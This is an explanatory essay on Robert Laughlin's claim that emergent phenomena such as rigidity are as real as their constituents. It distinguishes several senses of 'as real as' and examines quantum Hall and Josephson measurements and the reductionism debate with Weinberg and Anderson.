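# Are emergent phenomena as real as what they are made of? Laughlin's thesis and the debate over higher-level reality

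## What Laughlin claims, and what "as real as" can mean

Emergent properties or behaviours are those that a whole has but its parts individually do not. Rigidity is an example. If you push one end of an iron bar, the other end moves too, although no iron atom is rigid, nor is any electron or nucleus inside it. Philosophers and scientists have argued since the 1870s about how real such properties are. One view is that only the atoms really exist, and "rigid" is a convenient word for how large numbers of them behave. Another is that the bar's rigidity is as real as its atoms. Robert Laughlin, a Stanford physicist who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize for work on the fractional quantum Hall effect (a collective behaviour of electrons in a strong magnetic field), has defended a version of the second view that relies more on physics than on philosophy.

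The origin of rigidity is well understood. In a crystal, the atoms settle into a repeating lattice because that arrangement has the lowest energy. Heat keeps every atom jiggling about its place, but the displacements do not accumulate, as the physicist Frank Close explains in *Me and My Breakfast Cereal*, in the London Review of Books, so the pattern holds over long distances. Pulling one atom out of line takes energy, while shifting all of them together takes none, so a push at one end moves the whole bar. With enough heat, the pattern breaks down and the material flows. The philosopher Margaret Morrison (2006), in *Emergence, Reduction, and Theoretical Principles*, points out that rigidity appears only with "enough" particles at a low "enough" temperature, and that helium atoms do not form a crystal however cold they get (though this is true only at ordinary pressure). The atoms and the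 laws of their motion are the *substrate*, meaning the lower-level things and laws from which the emergent phenomenon arises.

### From Anderson to Abbott

The modern form of the argument goes back to a 1967 lecture by the physicist Philip Anderson, published as *More Is Different* (Anderson 1972). Anderson accepted *reductionism*, the view that the lowest-level facts and laws fix all the higher-level ones and in principle explain them. People infer from this that if we can reduce everything to simple laws, we can also start from those laws and "reconstruct the universe". Anderson called this inference the *constructionist hypothesis* and rejected it. He was partly objecting to snobbery. A leader in materials science had told a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter physics that there were few or no such problems, since the fundamental laws were already known and the rest was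 application.

Anderson argues from a series of increasingly large systems. In quantum mechanics, a truly stationary state must have the same symmetry as the laws of motion. The ammonia molecule is a lopsided pyramid, but it satisfies this rule by turning inside out some thirty billion times a second, so that on average it points neither way. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms never flips, and a large crystal with a built-in electric polarity would take longer than the age of the universe to reverse. The same laws apply at every size, yet the large system stays in a state with less symmetry than those laws have, which physicists call *broken symmetry*. Rigidity is a related phenomenon. The laws are the same at every point of space, but the atoms of a crystal occupy particular points. Because their energy is lower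 when their relative positions are fixed, "only the body as a whole" can respond to a push. Anderson thought "rigidity" an apt word for superconductors and superfluids too, and *Condensed matter physics is about how order emerges from disorder* (2026) still introduces states of matter in terms of broken symmetry and the rigidity that accompanies ordering.

He claimed that understanding the higher levels takes research "as fundamental in its nature as any other". This was a claim about research, not about whether crystals are as real as atoms. A more recent discussion, *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity*, concludes from his table of sciences, where each science obeys the laws of the one below, that "obey" and "determine" are not synonyms. This is right about the laws taken alone, since nothing in quantum mechanics settles where in space a given lattice will sit. But it does not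 follow that any feature of the lattice is independent of its atoms. Two pieces of matter alike in every atomic detail would be equally rigid. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*, meaning that there can be no difference at the higher level without some difference at the lower. It runs one way only, because many different atomic arrangements make a rigid body (*multiple realizability*).

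Laughlin took up Anderson's examples and drew a stronger conclusion from them. Laughlin (1999), in *Nobel Lecture*, defined an emergent phenomenon as a low-energy collective effect of huge numbers of particles that nobody can rigorously deduce from the microscopic equations, and that disappears when the system is taken apart. Anderson had not made underivability part of the definition. The lecture is also where Laughlin comes closest to saying that emergent phenomena are as real as what they are made of. In a crystal, sound comes in units called phonons. A phonon travels freely, does not decay, carries momentum and energy, and interacts by simple rules. Laughlin said that if an excitation behaves like a particle, quantum physics gives no logical grounds for treating the two as different, which is why physicists call both of them particles.

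Laughlin and David Pines then introduced terms for this idea in *The Theory of Everything*, a paper of January 2000. The paper starts from the quantum equation for electrons and nuclei, which covers air, rocks and people but which nobody can solve accurately for more than about ten particles. It defines a *quantum protectorate* as a stable state of matter whose generic low-energy properties depend on "a higher organizing principle and nothing else". Their simplest example is the crystal. Its broken symmetry makes it elastic over long distances, and this elasticity lets it carry transverse and longitudinal sound, whatever atoms it is made of. Measuring a crystal's acoustics therefore reveals little about its atomic structure. Laughlin and Pines expected "a hierarchy of Theories of Things" instead of one final theory. *The Middle Way*, a companion article by Laughlin, Pines and colleagues (2000)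 in the same journal issue, says more carefully that the organizing principles grow out of the microscopic rules but are in a real sense independent of them.

Laughlin used much stronger language in 2005. In *A Different Universe*, a book for general readers, Laughlin (2005) calls collective principles of organization "the true source of physical law", perhaps including the most fundamental laws we know. *Reinventing Physics*, an essay adapted from the book for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, goes further. Laughlin writes there that "all physical law we know about has collective origins" and that "the distinction between fundamental laws and the laws descending from them" is a myth. The essay opens with Laughlin asking his father-in-law, who had always supposed that laws cause organization and never the reverse, whether legislatures make laws or laws make legislatures. That April, Laughlin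 told an audience at Johns Hopkins that thinking of laws such as relativity as fundamental rather than emergent is "simply ideology", as David Corrigan (2005) reported in the student newspaper article *Nobel laureate argues for emergence theory*.

The best-known formula about equal reality in this debate comes not from Laughlin but from the computer scientist Russ Abbott, whose 2006 paper *Emergence Explained* set out to support Laughlin with an idea from software. An *abstraction* here describes a structure or mechanism without mentioning what it consists of. An *implementation* is a physical arrangement whose parts and changes match that description. "A three-dimensional lattice with forces between its components" is an abstraction, and given the shape of the lattice and the strengths of the forces, one can work out how it behaves without knowing what sits at the lattice points. Ice implements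 this abstraction within limits. A handful of water molecules is too few, and above the melting point the forces no longer hold the lattice together. Abbott concludes that "when nature implements an abstraction", the phenomena the abstraction describes are as real as any others, and the abstraction is "just as valid a description" of that side of nature as any other description is of any other side.

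Abbott equates an implementation with Laughlin's protectorate. The two match less closely than he suggests, because a protectorate is by definition insensitive to detail, while an implementation can be fragile. One broken wire can stop a computer from implementing its program. He calls the phenomena "epiphenomena". Philosophers ordinarily use *epiphenomenon* for a by-product with no effects, as a car's shadow has no effect on the car. Abbott means a phenomenon that one can describe without reference to what brings it about, and he treats "epiphenomenal" and "emergent" as synonyms. His example is Brownian motion, the jitter of fine grains in a fluid, which people could describe before Einstein traced it to collisions with molecules.

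### Three claims that run together

Laughlin makes at least three claims, sometimes within a page of one another: that emergent things are as real as their constituents, that the laws of emergent things do not depend on microscopic detail, and that exact emergent laws are more fundamental than microscopic ones.

Laughlin argues for equal reality mainly in the case of particles, based on how they behave. Laughlin and Pines write that the excitations of a protectorate are particles "in exactly the same sense" as an electron in empty space, because they carry momentum and energy and scatter off one another by simple rules. If a phonon meets the same criteria as an electron, there seems to be no reason not to call it a particle too.

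"And nothing else" is too strong a claim of independence for a solid. Sound travels several times faster in diamond than in lead because the atoms are different. The form of the law stays the same when the atoms change: there is sound, it comes in these two kinds, and its frequency depends on wavelength in the usual way. The quantum Hall and Josephson effects are more striking because even the numbers stay the same. The independence also has limits. *The Middle Way* describes it as stability against *small* changes in the underlying equations, and the Nobel lecture allows that even a small change can sometimes put a very large system into a different phase.

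Neither of these two claims implies the other. A sandcastle exists even though its shape depends on where the grains lie. The average household of 2.4 people is insensitive to nearly every detail of any particular household, but no actual household has 2.4 people.

Laughlin also makes a claim about what is fundamental that goes beyond Abbott's sentence. Abbott says the theory of lattices is as good as the theory of atoms, whereas Laughlin gives organization priority as the source of law. He writes in the book: "Law instead follows from collective behavior". A reader can accept Abbott's sentence and reject this claim. Abbott himself privileges the bottom level, since he holds that the only forces at work anywhere are the fundamental ones.

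Laughlin's wording is inconsistent. He calls the distinction between fundamental and descended laws a myth, which implies that no law is more fundamental than another. But he also calls organization the true source of law, which implies that there is a distinction and that the usual ranking is upside down. He qualifies his boldest line too, saying that the ordinary view is backward "as a practical matter", which could make it a remark about how physicists discover laws. The physicist Anthony Leggett (2005), reviewing *A Different Universe*, singled out the collective origin of *all* physical law as the most radical part of the thesis. It is radical because it has to hold for relativity and the vacuum as well as for solids, which the rigidity of an iron bar cannot establish.

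Leggett also noticed that Laughlin, despite his claims to be radical, endorses reductionism. "All physicists are reductionists at heart, myself included", Laughlin writes in the *Chronicle* essay. But he defines reductionism there as the belief that dividing things into smaller parts will always clarify them. This is close to what the particle physicist Steven Weinberg called "petty" reductionism, the doctrine that things behave as they do because of their constituents. Laughlin disputes Weinberg's "grand" reductionism, which holds that all scientific laws trace back to a few simple universal ones.

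This makes him hard to place in the usual philosophical division between weak and strong emergence. A property is *weakly* emergent if one could in principle derive it from the substrate, however unexpected it is, and *strongly* emergent if one could not. C. D. Broad gave the classic statement of strong emergence in 1925. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes his view that the property could not be deduced, "even in theory", from the most complete knowledge of the parts, in isolation or in other wholes. Anderson's reductionism puts him on the weak side, and Abbott sets strong emergence aside. Laughlin and Pines write that no deductive link exists between the microscopic equations and the exact effects, which sounds like Broad. Yet in the *Chronicle* Laughlin says something Broad would hardly have said, that simple organizational phenomena let us "demonstrate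 with certainty that they are ruled by microscopic laws".

### Four senses of "as real as"

Corrigan reports that Laughlin showed a drawing at Johns Hopkins of a girl skating on ice, with an unfrozen pond close by. Laughlin said the water and the ice are identical at the atomic scale and differ only in their large-scale pattern. The drawing helps distinguish the different things "as real as" might mean.

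"As real as" might just mean that emergent phenomena exist at all. The ice is rigid and the water is not, and anyone who says rigidity doesn't exist has to explain away the difference that decides whether the girl gets wet. In this sense the thesis is true but claims rather little. Even a philosopher who insists that there are only molecules, variously arranged, will normally accept that they are arranged differently in ice and in water.

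A more interesting sense is existence independent of observers. *Greater than the parts*, a review of ways to quantify emergence, describes an extreme reductionism on which coarse-grained explanations are "mere byproducts of our limited knowledge" or computing power. On that view, we use the word "rigid" only because of our own limits, and a being who could follow every molecule would have no use for it. Laughlin would answer with the freezing point. A passage from his book, reproduced in the ISSS's *Sharp Phase Transition is Signature (Laughlin)*, calls a sharp phase transition an "unambiguous signature" of organization, and a pond freezes at a definite temperature whether or not anyone is watching. Abbott describes an epiphenomenon as another way of "apprehending or perceiving" a state of affairs, which can sound like disagreement, but he adds that the conceptualizing only has to be possible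 and nobody need actually do it. Even the being who follows every molecule will find that ice holds a skater and liquid water does not, so for ice the thesis looks true in this sense too.

Abbott and Laughlin both say that emergent phenomena are as real as any others, but they seem to disagree if "real" means having effects of one's own. The question is then whether rigid ice does anything, such as holding the girl up, that its molecules do not. Abbott insists that only the fundamental forces do anything. Discussing patterns in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, he calls epiphenomena "causally powerless", and he thinks it may be literally incorrect to say that one billiard ball pushes another, even though that way of talking is indispensable. He therefore denies that emergent phenomena are as real in this sense. Laughlin writes as though they are. Among the phonon's credentials,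 he lists that it mediates the attraction responsible for conventional superconductivity.

Finally, "as real as" can mean as fundamental as. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fundamentality* (2018) gives an influential definition based on ontological independence, on which something is fundamental if it does not exist in virtue of anything else. Rigidity fails this test because it cannot exist without the molecules, which remain when the ice melts. Laughlin says much the same of the phonon, which ceases to have meaning once the crystal is in pieces. In this sense, the thesis is false of ice on his own description of the physics. He could answer that electrons are also collective effects, excitations of a vacuum that resembles a phase of matter, but that would make electrons dependent too without making ice fundamental.

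People easily slip from saying that a thing depends on something else to doubting that it exists, but the first doesn't imply the second. In a 2003 passage reproduced in the bibliography at ontology.co, the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer describes a common attitude that the entities at the bottom level are primarily real and the rest are "at best derivative, if real at all". The ice on a pond is derivative, but it would be odd to doubt that it is real while skating on it.

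Physicists add to the confusion by applying "fundamental" to laws and constants as well as to things. *More fundamentalism* (2009), a blog post on the book, quotes Laughlin's complaint that the word is used for two ideas that are "exact opposites". When an experiment gives the same exact value every time, the exactness may be taken as a sign of the primitive building blocks, or as a collective effect produced by a principle of organization. In the second sense, a law about solids could be fundamental even though every solid depends on its atoms. Laughlin's evidence for such laws is that some laboratory values repeat to one part in ten billion in samples full of imperfections.

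## Laboratory measurements that do not depend on the material

Those values come mainly from two effects, the quantum Hall effect and the Josephson effect. In each, an electrical measurement on a chip yields a simple combination of *e*, the charge of one electron, and *h*, Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum phenomena. Laughlin and Pines find it odd that this works, because physicists can solve the equations for the electrons in such a chip only approximately, and "exact results cannot be predicted by approximate calculations". They conclude that something other than the microscopic equations makes the results exact.

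The argument is persuasive largely because the chips are so imperfect. In his Nobel lecture, Laughlin describes their flaws. Manufacturers make a silicon transistor by oxidizing the surface of the silicon. The atoms of silicon and its oxide have different spacings, so the surface ends up strained and full of broken bonds. In the gallium arsenide devices, aluminium atoms sit at random places in the alloy next to the electrons. If details like these set the measured value, it would differ from chip to chip. It doesn't, so Laughlin rules them out as the cause. A footnote in *The Chern-Simons Fermi Liquid Description of Fractional Quantum Hall States* points out that atomic physicists have measured some things more precisely, to a part in 10¹⁴ or better, but not in a system "full of all sorts of impurities and other garbage".

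### The quantum Hall effect

Edwin Hall discovered the classical Hall effect in 1879. A current flows along a flat strip of metal while a magnetic field passes through the strip at right angles. The field pushes the moving electrons towards one edge, so a voltage builds up across the strip. This sideways voltage divided by the current is the Hall resistance. For a thin sheet it equals B/(ne), where B is the strength of the field, n is the number of electrons per unit area and e is the size of the electron's charge. A graph of the resistance against the field is a straight line whose slope depends on n, which varies from sample to sample.

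To get the quantum effect, experimenters confine electrons to the boundary between two semiconductors, in a layer about a nanometre thick, and cool the device until the electrons can move only within that layer. They then apply a field of several tesla. Lederer (2018), in *The Quantum Hall Effects*, gives an elementary account of what follows. Each electron moves in circles, and quantum mechanics allows this motion only certain energies, called Landau levels. Every level has room for the same number of electrons per unit area, eB/h. The *filling factor* ν is the number of electrons divided by the number of places in one level, so ν = 2 means that two levels are exactly full. Putting n = νeB/h into Hall's formula gives

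R = B/(ne) = h/(νe²).

The field and the density of electrons have both dropped out. At ν = 1 the resistance is 25,812.807 ohms, the value that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures lists for h/e² in BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the ampere* (2019). (A long review by the physicist Ross McKenzie, McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives the unit as h/2e². That is the resistance at ν = 2, about 12,906.4 ohms, where metrologists often work.)

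This shows only that Hall's straight line passes through certain values at certain fields. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing found that as the field or the number of electrons changes, the Hall resistance stays at one of those values over a wide range, then climbs to the next flat stretch, or *plateau*. On a plateau, the ordinary resistance along the strip falls almost to zero.

Impurities in the sheet cause the plateaus. They make its electrical landscape uneven, so some of the places in each Landau level belong to electrons stuck circling a single hill or valley. These *localized* electrons carry no current across the sample. When experimenters add a few more electrons, these fill localized places and the current does not change. Laughlin shows that a perfectly uniform strip would give Hall's straight line and no plateaus. In a model that R. E. Prange solved in 1981, an impurity traps one place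 in each level, and the remaining electrons carry just enough extra current to make up the loss. A more general argument of Laughlin's, which mathematical physicists later made rigorous, extends this result to many other kinds of impurity.

Experimenters found that current flowed through the sheet with almost no resistance. According to Lederer, the standard prediction had been that electrons in a strong field would settle into a crystal of their own, which defects would pin in place, making the sheet an insulator.

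In 1982 Daniel Tsui, Horst Stormer and Arthur Gossard found plateaus at fractional filling factors, using stronger fields, lower temperatures and cleaner samples. At ν = 1/3, where the lowest level is only a third full, the resistance is 3h/e², or 77,438.4 ohms. The account above does not predict a plateau there. Europhysics News (1999) explained that the integer effect comes from the quantization of each electron's energy of motion, whereas the fractional effect comes from the repulsion between electrons. At certain densities the electrons can stay apart especially well, and they form a fluid that resists any change of density. Yet the two effects look almost the same in the laboratory. Laughlin says the only qualitative difference is the size of the steps.

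### The Josephson effect and flux quantization

The Josephson effect occurs where a thin barrier separates two superconductors. Electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and all the pairs share a single quantum wave. The current through the barrier is I = I₀ sin φ, where the phase difference φ is how far the wave on one side is ahead of the wave on the other, and I₀ is the most current the junction can carry without a voltage. A steady voltage V makes φ grow at a constant rate, so the current oscillates 2eV/h times a second.

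Microwaves of frequency f can synchronize this swinging with their own oscillation. The voltage across the junction then stays on one of a series of steps, V = nhf/2e, where n is a whole number, even if the current through the junction varies somewhat. Brian Josephson predicted the effect in 1962, and Sidney Shapiro observed the steps a year later (Poirier, Djordjevic and colleagues, 2019, *The ampere and the electrical units in the quantum era*). The ratio of frequency to voltage on the first step, 2e/h, is 483,597.85 gigahertz per volt. Microwaves at 70 gigahertz therefore give steps of about 144.75 microvolts, and a one-volt standard that uses the first step needs a chain of about 6,900 junctions.

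The shared wave also explains why magnetic flux through a superconducting ring comes in fixed amounts. The wave has to match up with itself after one trip around the ring, which is possible only if the flux through the hole is a whole multiple of h/2e, about 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ weber. McKenzie compares this to a similar effect in superfluids, liquids that flow without friction. In a rotating container, a superfluid's circulation increases in steps of h/M, where M is the mass of one of its atoms.

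The steps in a superfluid are as sharp as flux steps, but their size depends on the substance. A liquid made of heavier atoms would have smaller steps. Flux steps are the same size in lead and niobium because both metals contain the same electrons, paired in the same way. All materials therefore give the same number partly because of what they are made of.

The Josephson relation holds in very different junctions. *Numerical analysis of Josephson junction arrays for multi-order quantum voltage steps* (2024) describes voltage standards whose barriers are made of a niobium-silicon mixture, and tabletop standards that use yttrium barium copper oxide. The latter is a cuprate, one of the superconductors that Laughlin and Pines cite as the great failure of deduction from microscopic equations. An engineer can thus build a voltage standard on 2e/h without anyone knowing why the material superconducts.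 The engineer needs to know only one thing about the mechanism, that the electrons pair up, which is why the formula contains 2e rather than e.

### How closely the materials agree

In the 1980s Jaw-Shen Tsai and colleagues compared a junction of niobium, copper and niobium with a narrow bridge of indium, and the voltages agreed to 2 parts in 10¹⁶. Poirier and colleagues report that the voltages of two similar junctions later agreed to 3 parts in 10¹⁹. Such comparisons can be this precise because experimenters look only for a difference between the two voltages and don't need to know either one to nineteen digits.

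Quantum Hall devices are harder to compare. For a long time the best tests compared gallium arsenide with silicon, or two gallium arsenide devices with each other, and reached a precision of 2 or 3 parts in 10¹⁰. Graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, allowed a more demanding test. In the older materials the electrons move roughly like ordinary particles with a reduced mass, so the Landau levels are evenly spaced. In graphene they move as if they had no mass, and the levels get closer together as the energy rises. The Hall resistance should still be the same, because it depends on how many levels are full, not on their energies. *Graphene, universality of the quantum Hall effect and redefinition of the SI* (2011) reports a difference between gallium arsenide and graphene of −4.7 parts in 10¹¹, with an uncertainty of 8.6 parts in 10¹¹. *Graphene surpasses GaAs/AlGaAs for the application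 of the quantum Hall effect* (2015) reports agreement with an uncertainty of 8.2 parts in 10¹¹, using graphene grown by a different method.

These experiments show that the materials agree with one another, but not that they all give h/e². If every material were off by the same part in a billion, comparing them would not reveal it. *Precision comparison of the quantum Hall effect in graphene and gallium arsenide* (2012) makes this point and says that only an independent value of h/e² can settle it. One such value comes from the recoil of single atoms, and another from the magnetism of the electron together with the theory of quantum electrodynamics. Using these values, Poirier and colleagues put the discrepancy between the Hall value and h/e² at 2.2 ± 1.8 parts in 10⁸, and that between the Josephson value and 2e/h at −0.9 ± 1.5 parts in 10⁸. Both are consistent with zero, but this test is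 much looser than the comparisons between materials.

Laughlin used to answer students who thought the effects unimportant by opening a handbook and showing them that the accepted values of e and h came from these effects. Since 20 May 2019, the International System of Units has instead given e and h exact values by definition, and laboratories use the two effects to produce the volt and the ohm. A comparison between two Hall devices therefore tests whether the effect is universal and no longer contributes to a measurement of e. BIPM says that its official values for the two effects rest on an "assumption of the accuracy" of the formulas, though one with strong experimental and theoretical support.

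A newer device needs no external magnetic field during the measurement. Patel, Fijalkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Zero External Magnetic Field Quantum Standard of Resistance at the 10-9 Level*, used a nine-nanometre film of bismuth, antimony and tellurium with some vanadium added. They magnetized the film once, then switched the magnet off and relied on the film's own magnetism. At 34 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, and after extrapolation to zero current, the resistance differed from h/e² by 4.4 ± 8.7 parts per billion. Within this uncertainty, the value stays the same when the effect arises in a different way, as well as when the chemistry changes.

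Exactness still takes care to obtain. Above about 200 billionths of an ampere, the resistance of that film drifted away from h/e². *Toward a quantum resistance standard above liquid nitrogen temperature* (Yang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a device made by laying graphene on a crystal of chromium oxychloride. At 50 kelvin, which is unusually warm for such a measurement, its resistance was only 15 parts per billion from the expected value, with a total uncertainty of about 34 parts per billion. But at 100 kelvin the same device was off by about 2 parts per million. It also did worse at 1.5 kelvin than at 50, which the researchers attributed to their choice of gate voltages and to charge moving where the two materials meet.

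Metrologists need not choose devices by whether they give the right Hall resistance. According to the theory, the Hall resistance should be exact when the resistance along the strip vanishes, so researchers can adjust a device until that resistance is as low as possible and only then measure the Hall resistance. Patel and colleagues chose their gate voltage this way.

The fractional effect has been tested less stringently. *Direct Comparison of Fractional and Integer Quantized Hall Resistance* (Ahlers, Götz and Pierz, 2017) compared a device at ν = 1/3 with another at ν = 2. The first resistance should be exactly six times the second, and the measured ratio agreed to within about 12 parts in 10⁸. Both devices were gallium arsenide, so the experiment did not test whether the result holds in other materials.

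### Fractional charge, and fractional states in new materials

Laughlin's theory of the ν = 1/3 state predicted that disturbances in the electron fluid would behave like particles with charge e/3, a charge that no constituent of the chip has. In 1997 two groups looked for this charge in the noise of an electric current. A current fluctuates slightly because it is made of separate charges, and larger charges produce more noise for the same average current. If the charges cross at random, the noise is S = 2QI, where Q is the size of each charge and I is the average current. The researchers pinched the fluid into a narrow neck so that charges occasionally leaked from one edge to the other, then measured the noise of the leakage.

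de-Picciotto, Reznikov and Heiblum, in *Direct Observation of a Fractional Charge*, found the noise expected for charges of e/3. The other group, in *Observation of the e/3 fractionally charged Laughlin quasiparticles*, got the same charge and added a check. At low voltage, heat causes most of the noise, and the voltage at which the leaking charges take over also depends on their size. It too came out right for e/3.

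Laughlin was impressed but cautious. The charges in these experiments travel along the edge of the fluid, and he accepted that they might be a different phenomenon from the quasi-particles inside it. He thought the Hall resistance was the best measurement of the charge, especially in very dirty samples, where no idealized picture of the edge applies. Whether being able to count and steer quasi-particles makes them real is a separate question.

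Later experiments tested what happens when one quasi-particle travels all the way round another, which physicists call *braiding*. At ν = 1/3, theory predicts that the pair's joint quantum wave comes back shifted by a third of a cycle, whereas for two ordinary electrons it returns to where it started. In 2020 James Nakamura, Michael Manfra and colleagues at Purdue University sent quasi-particles along two paths around a small island of the fluid in gallium arsenide and let the paths interfere. The interference pattern jumped by about a third of a cycle when the number of quasi-particles on the island changed by one. A group in Paris reported the same year that colliding beams of quasi-particles produce correlations that electrons would not. In 2025 Thomas Werkmeister, Philip Kim and colleagues at Harvard saw jumps of a third of a cycle in graphene, so the prediction holds in at least two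 quite different materials.

Physicists have also found fractional states in materials that were not available to Tsui and Stormer. In 2023 Heonjoon Park, Xiaodong Xu and colleagues stacked two sheets of molybdenum ditelluride with a slight twist between them and, with no magnetic field, measured a Hall resistance within about one per cent of 3/2 times h/e². The following year Zhengguang Lu, Long Ju and colleagues found several fractions in five-layer graphene, again without a field. These results show that the same kind of state occurs in new materials, but one per cent is far less precise than a part in 10¹¹, so they do not show that its value is equally exact there.

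Experiments with atoms and light go further by replacing the electrons. Logan Clark, Jonathan Simon and colleagues made a two-particle version of Laughlin's state out of photons in 2020, and Julian Léonard, Markus Greiner and colleagues made one in 2023 from two rubidium atoms held in a grid of laser light. Neither atoms nor photons carry electric charge, so these experiments cannot reproduce the exact resistance of 77,438.4 ohms that made the effect famous. The fraction also differs. Both groups obtained the state that corresponds to ν = 1/2, because photons and rubidium atoms of this kind are bosons, which can share a quantum state, while electrons are fermions, which cannot. The particles still avoid one another in the same way, which makes this the strongest laboratory form of *multiple realizability*.

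### What would survive a change in the laws

Laughlin and Pines argue that the Josephson and Hall results are independent of more than a sample's impurities. They call the results "transcendent" because the results would remain exact "even if the Theory of Everything were changed". They use "Theory of Everything" to mean the quantum equation for electrons and nuclei.

Comparing samples can show that an effect does not depend on something only if that thing differs between the samples. These samples differ in their chemical elements, the shape of the device, the amount of dirt, the density of the electrons and the source of the magnetism. But every sample obeys quantum mechanics with the same h, and every sample in the precision comparisons contains electrons with the same e, so the experiments cannot show whether the effects depend on these shared features. Laughlin made this point on the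 day of his Nobel Prize, when he described the effect as "ordinary particles, obeying ordinary quantum mechanical laws", behaving in unprecedented ways (Stanford News, 1998).

In his lecture, Laughlin gives a better argument for the claim. He imagines a sample in which the electron's mass changes slowly across space, from its real value to one at which his theory of the ν = 1/3 state is exact. As long as disturbing the fluid takes a definite minimum energy (a *gap*) everywhere in the sample, the quasi-particles in the realistic region must have a charge of exactly e/3 too. The same reasoning covers other gradual changes to the equations. Nobody can alter an electron's mass, but an electron in the semiconductor gallium arsenide responds to forces as if it had about a fifteenth of its normal mass. The integer Hall resistance there matches that of graphene, where the effective mass is zero.

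The claim is right about a wide range of changes. If electrons were heavier, or repelled one another a little differently, the plateaus would still occur at the same multiples of h/e². If e had a different value, the plateaus would move, but the formula would still hold.

Other changes would destroy the effects. If h were zero, there would be no Landau levels, and only Hall's straight line would remain. If electrons differed slightly in charge, there would be no single e to put in the formula. In his argument, Laughlin counts how many electrons cross the sample when the magnetic flux through a loop rises by one quantum. He says that the Hall resistance is exact because it measures the charge of the particle being moved. The argument also needs *gauge invariance*, a feature of the laws of electromagnetism which guarantees that the electrons in the loop obey the same equations after the flux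 has risen by one quantum as they did before. Without it, the electrons need not end up in an equivalent state, and the counting fails. The Josephson effect would vanish if electrons did not attract one another enough to pair. If they gathered in fours, the steps would be half the size.

Some of the conditions are easy to break even though the laws of nature stay the same. Heat or a large current spoils a Hall plateau. A magnetic field strong enough for the quantum Hall effect ruins a Josephson standard, so Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A unified quantum electrical platform for synchronous metrological realization of volt*, built elaborate shielding to run both devices in one refrigerator. They kept the field at 6 tesla at the Hall device and below 50 billionths of a tesla at the Josephson device, 27 centimetres away.

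"Even if the Theory of Everything were changed" is therefore best read to mean that the effects would survive any change that keeps quantum mechanics, a single unit of charge, gauge invariance and a stable state of the right kind. This is still a striking amount of independence. But the first three are features of the microscopic theory, so the organizing principle depends on that theory's general form, but not on most of its details.

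Laughlin and Pines also say that the underlying theory can easily have "no measurable consequences whatsoever" at low energies. This may not be strictly true for the Hall resistance. Poirier and colleagues mention a calculation in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, predicting that a magnetic field slightly alters the electron's effective charge. At 20 tesla, this would shift the resistance by one part in 10²¹, which is tens of billions of times smaller than the uncertainty of the best comparisons between materials.

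## Whether higher-level laws can be derived from the microscopic equations

Laughlin and Pines conclude from these measurements that the exact values cannot be deduced from the microscopic equations. They complain that many physicists would rather believe in an undiscovered chain of deduction than accept that "there is no link". If they are right, the laws of the Hall effect are independent of the microscopic details in a stronger sense than any experiment could show. The exact values would be impossible to deduce from those details, as well as unaffected by changes in them.

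Steven Weinberg thought the opposite, and defended his view during the debate over the Superconducting Supercollider, a planned particle accelerator 53 miles around with a budget of $4.4 billion. When two committees of the US Congress held hearings on it in 1987, Weinberg supported the project and Anderson opposed it. In *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*, Weinberg (1987) conceded that particle physics was no more profound than the physics of solids, and less likely to lead quickly to new technology. He still thought it more fundamental, because of where explanations lead. Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and quantum mechanics explains chemistry. Weinberg pictured each such explanation as an arrow, and observed that the arrows seem to lead back to a common source. He called this "objective reductionism", and meant it as a fact about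 nature, not as advice on how to do research.

Reductionism would be poor advice for research. Weinberg said that even if a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, its output would be a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognize turbulence or temperature. In *Reductionism Redux*, a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books, he added that forecasters may do well to think about cold fronts, but that no law of weather is logically independent of physics. Anderson (2002), in *Facing Up*, a review of Weinberg's collected essays, agreed with 99 per cent of Weinberg's opinions but saw science as more like a web than a tree.

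For chemistry, Weinberg gave "in principle" a definite meaning. Quantum mechanics describes the electrons in a molecule by a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of them. According to the *variational principle*, no wavefunction has a lower average energy than the true lowest-energy state, or *ground state*. One can therefore keep trying wavefunctions and keep whichever gives the lowest energy. With a big enough computer and enough patience, this gets as close to the right answer as one likes. For atomic nuclei Weinberg knew of no such procedure, and he admitted that he was not sure what "in principle" meant there. (Physicists have made progress since. In 2008 Stephan Dürr and colleagues calculated the mass of the proton from the theory of quarks to within a few per cent.)

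### The case for "no link"

Laughlin and Pines object that no computer will ever be big enough for the calculation. If the wavefunction of one particle takes N numbers to record, the wavefunction of k particles takes Nᵏ. A coarse grid with ten points along each side of a cube has 1,000 points, so ten particles need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, numbers. Each further particle multiplies the total by 1,000.

This is a serious obstacle to writing down the whole wavefunction, but other methods avoid it. Density functional theory, which is widely used in materials science, replaces the wavefunction with the density of the electrons, which takes 1,000 numbers on the same grid however many electrons there are. It is exact in principle, but in practice it relies on approximate formulas, and Laughlin and Pines describe such schemes as an art that depends on experiment for guidance. A quantum computer could hold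 the ten-particle wavefunction in about a hundred quantum bits, though finding the right wavefunction might still be hard. Leggett complained that Laughlin's book dismisses quantum computing in a single page. Some systems of 10²³ particles also have equations that can be solved by hand.

Their other argument is that approximate calculations cannot predict exact results. But an estimate can settle an exact value if one can also prove that the answer is a whole number. Someone who works out that a room holds 11.9 people, give or take 0.3, knows that it holds twelve. The exact Hall values come from whole numbers and simple fractions, so predicting them depends on whether one can prove from the microscopic equations that the numbers must be of this kind. Such a proof need not involve solving the equations.

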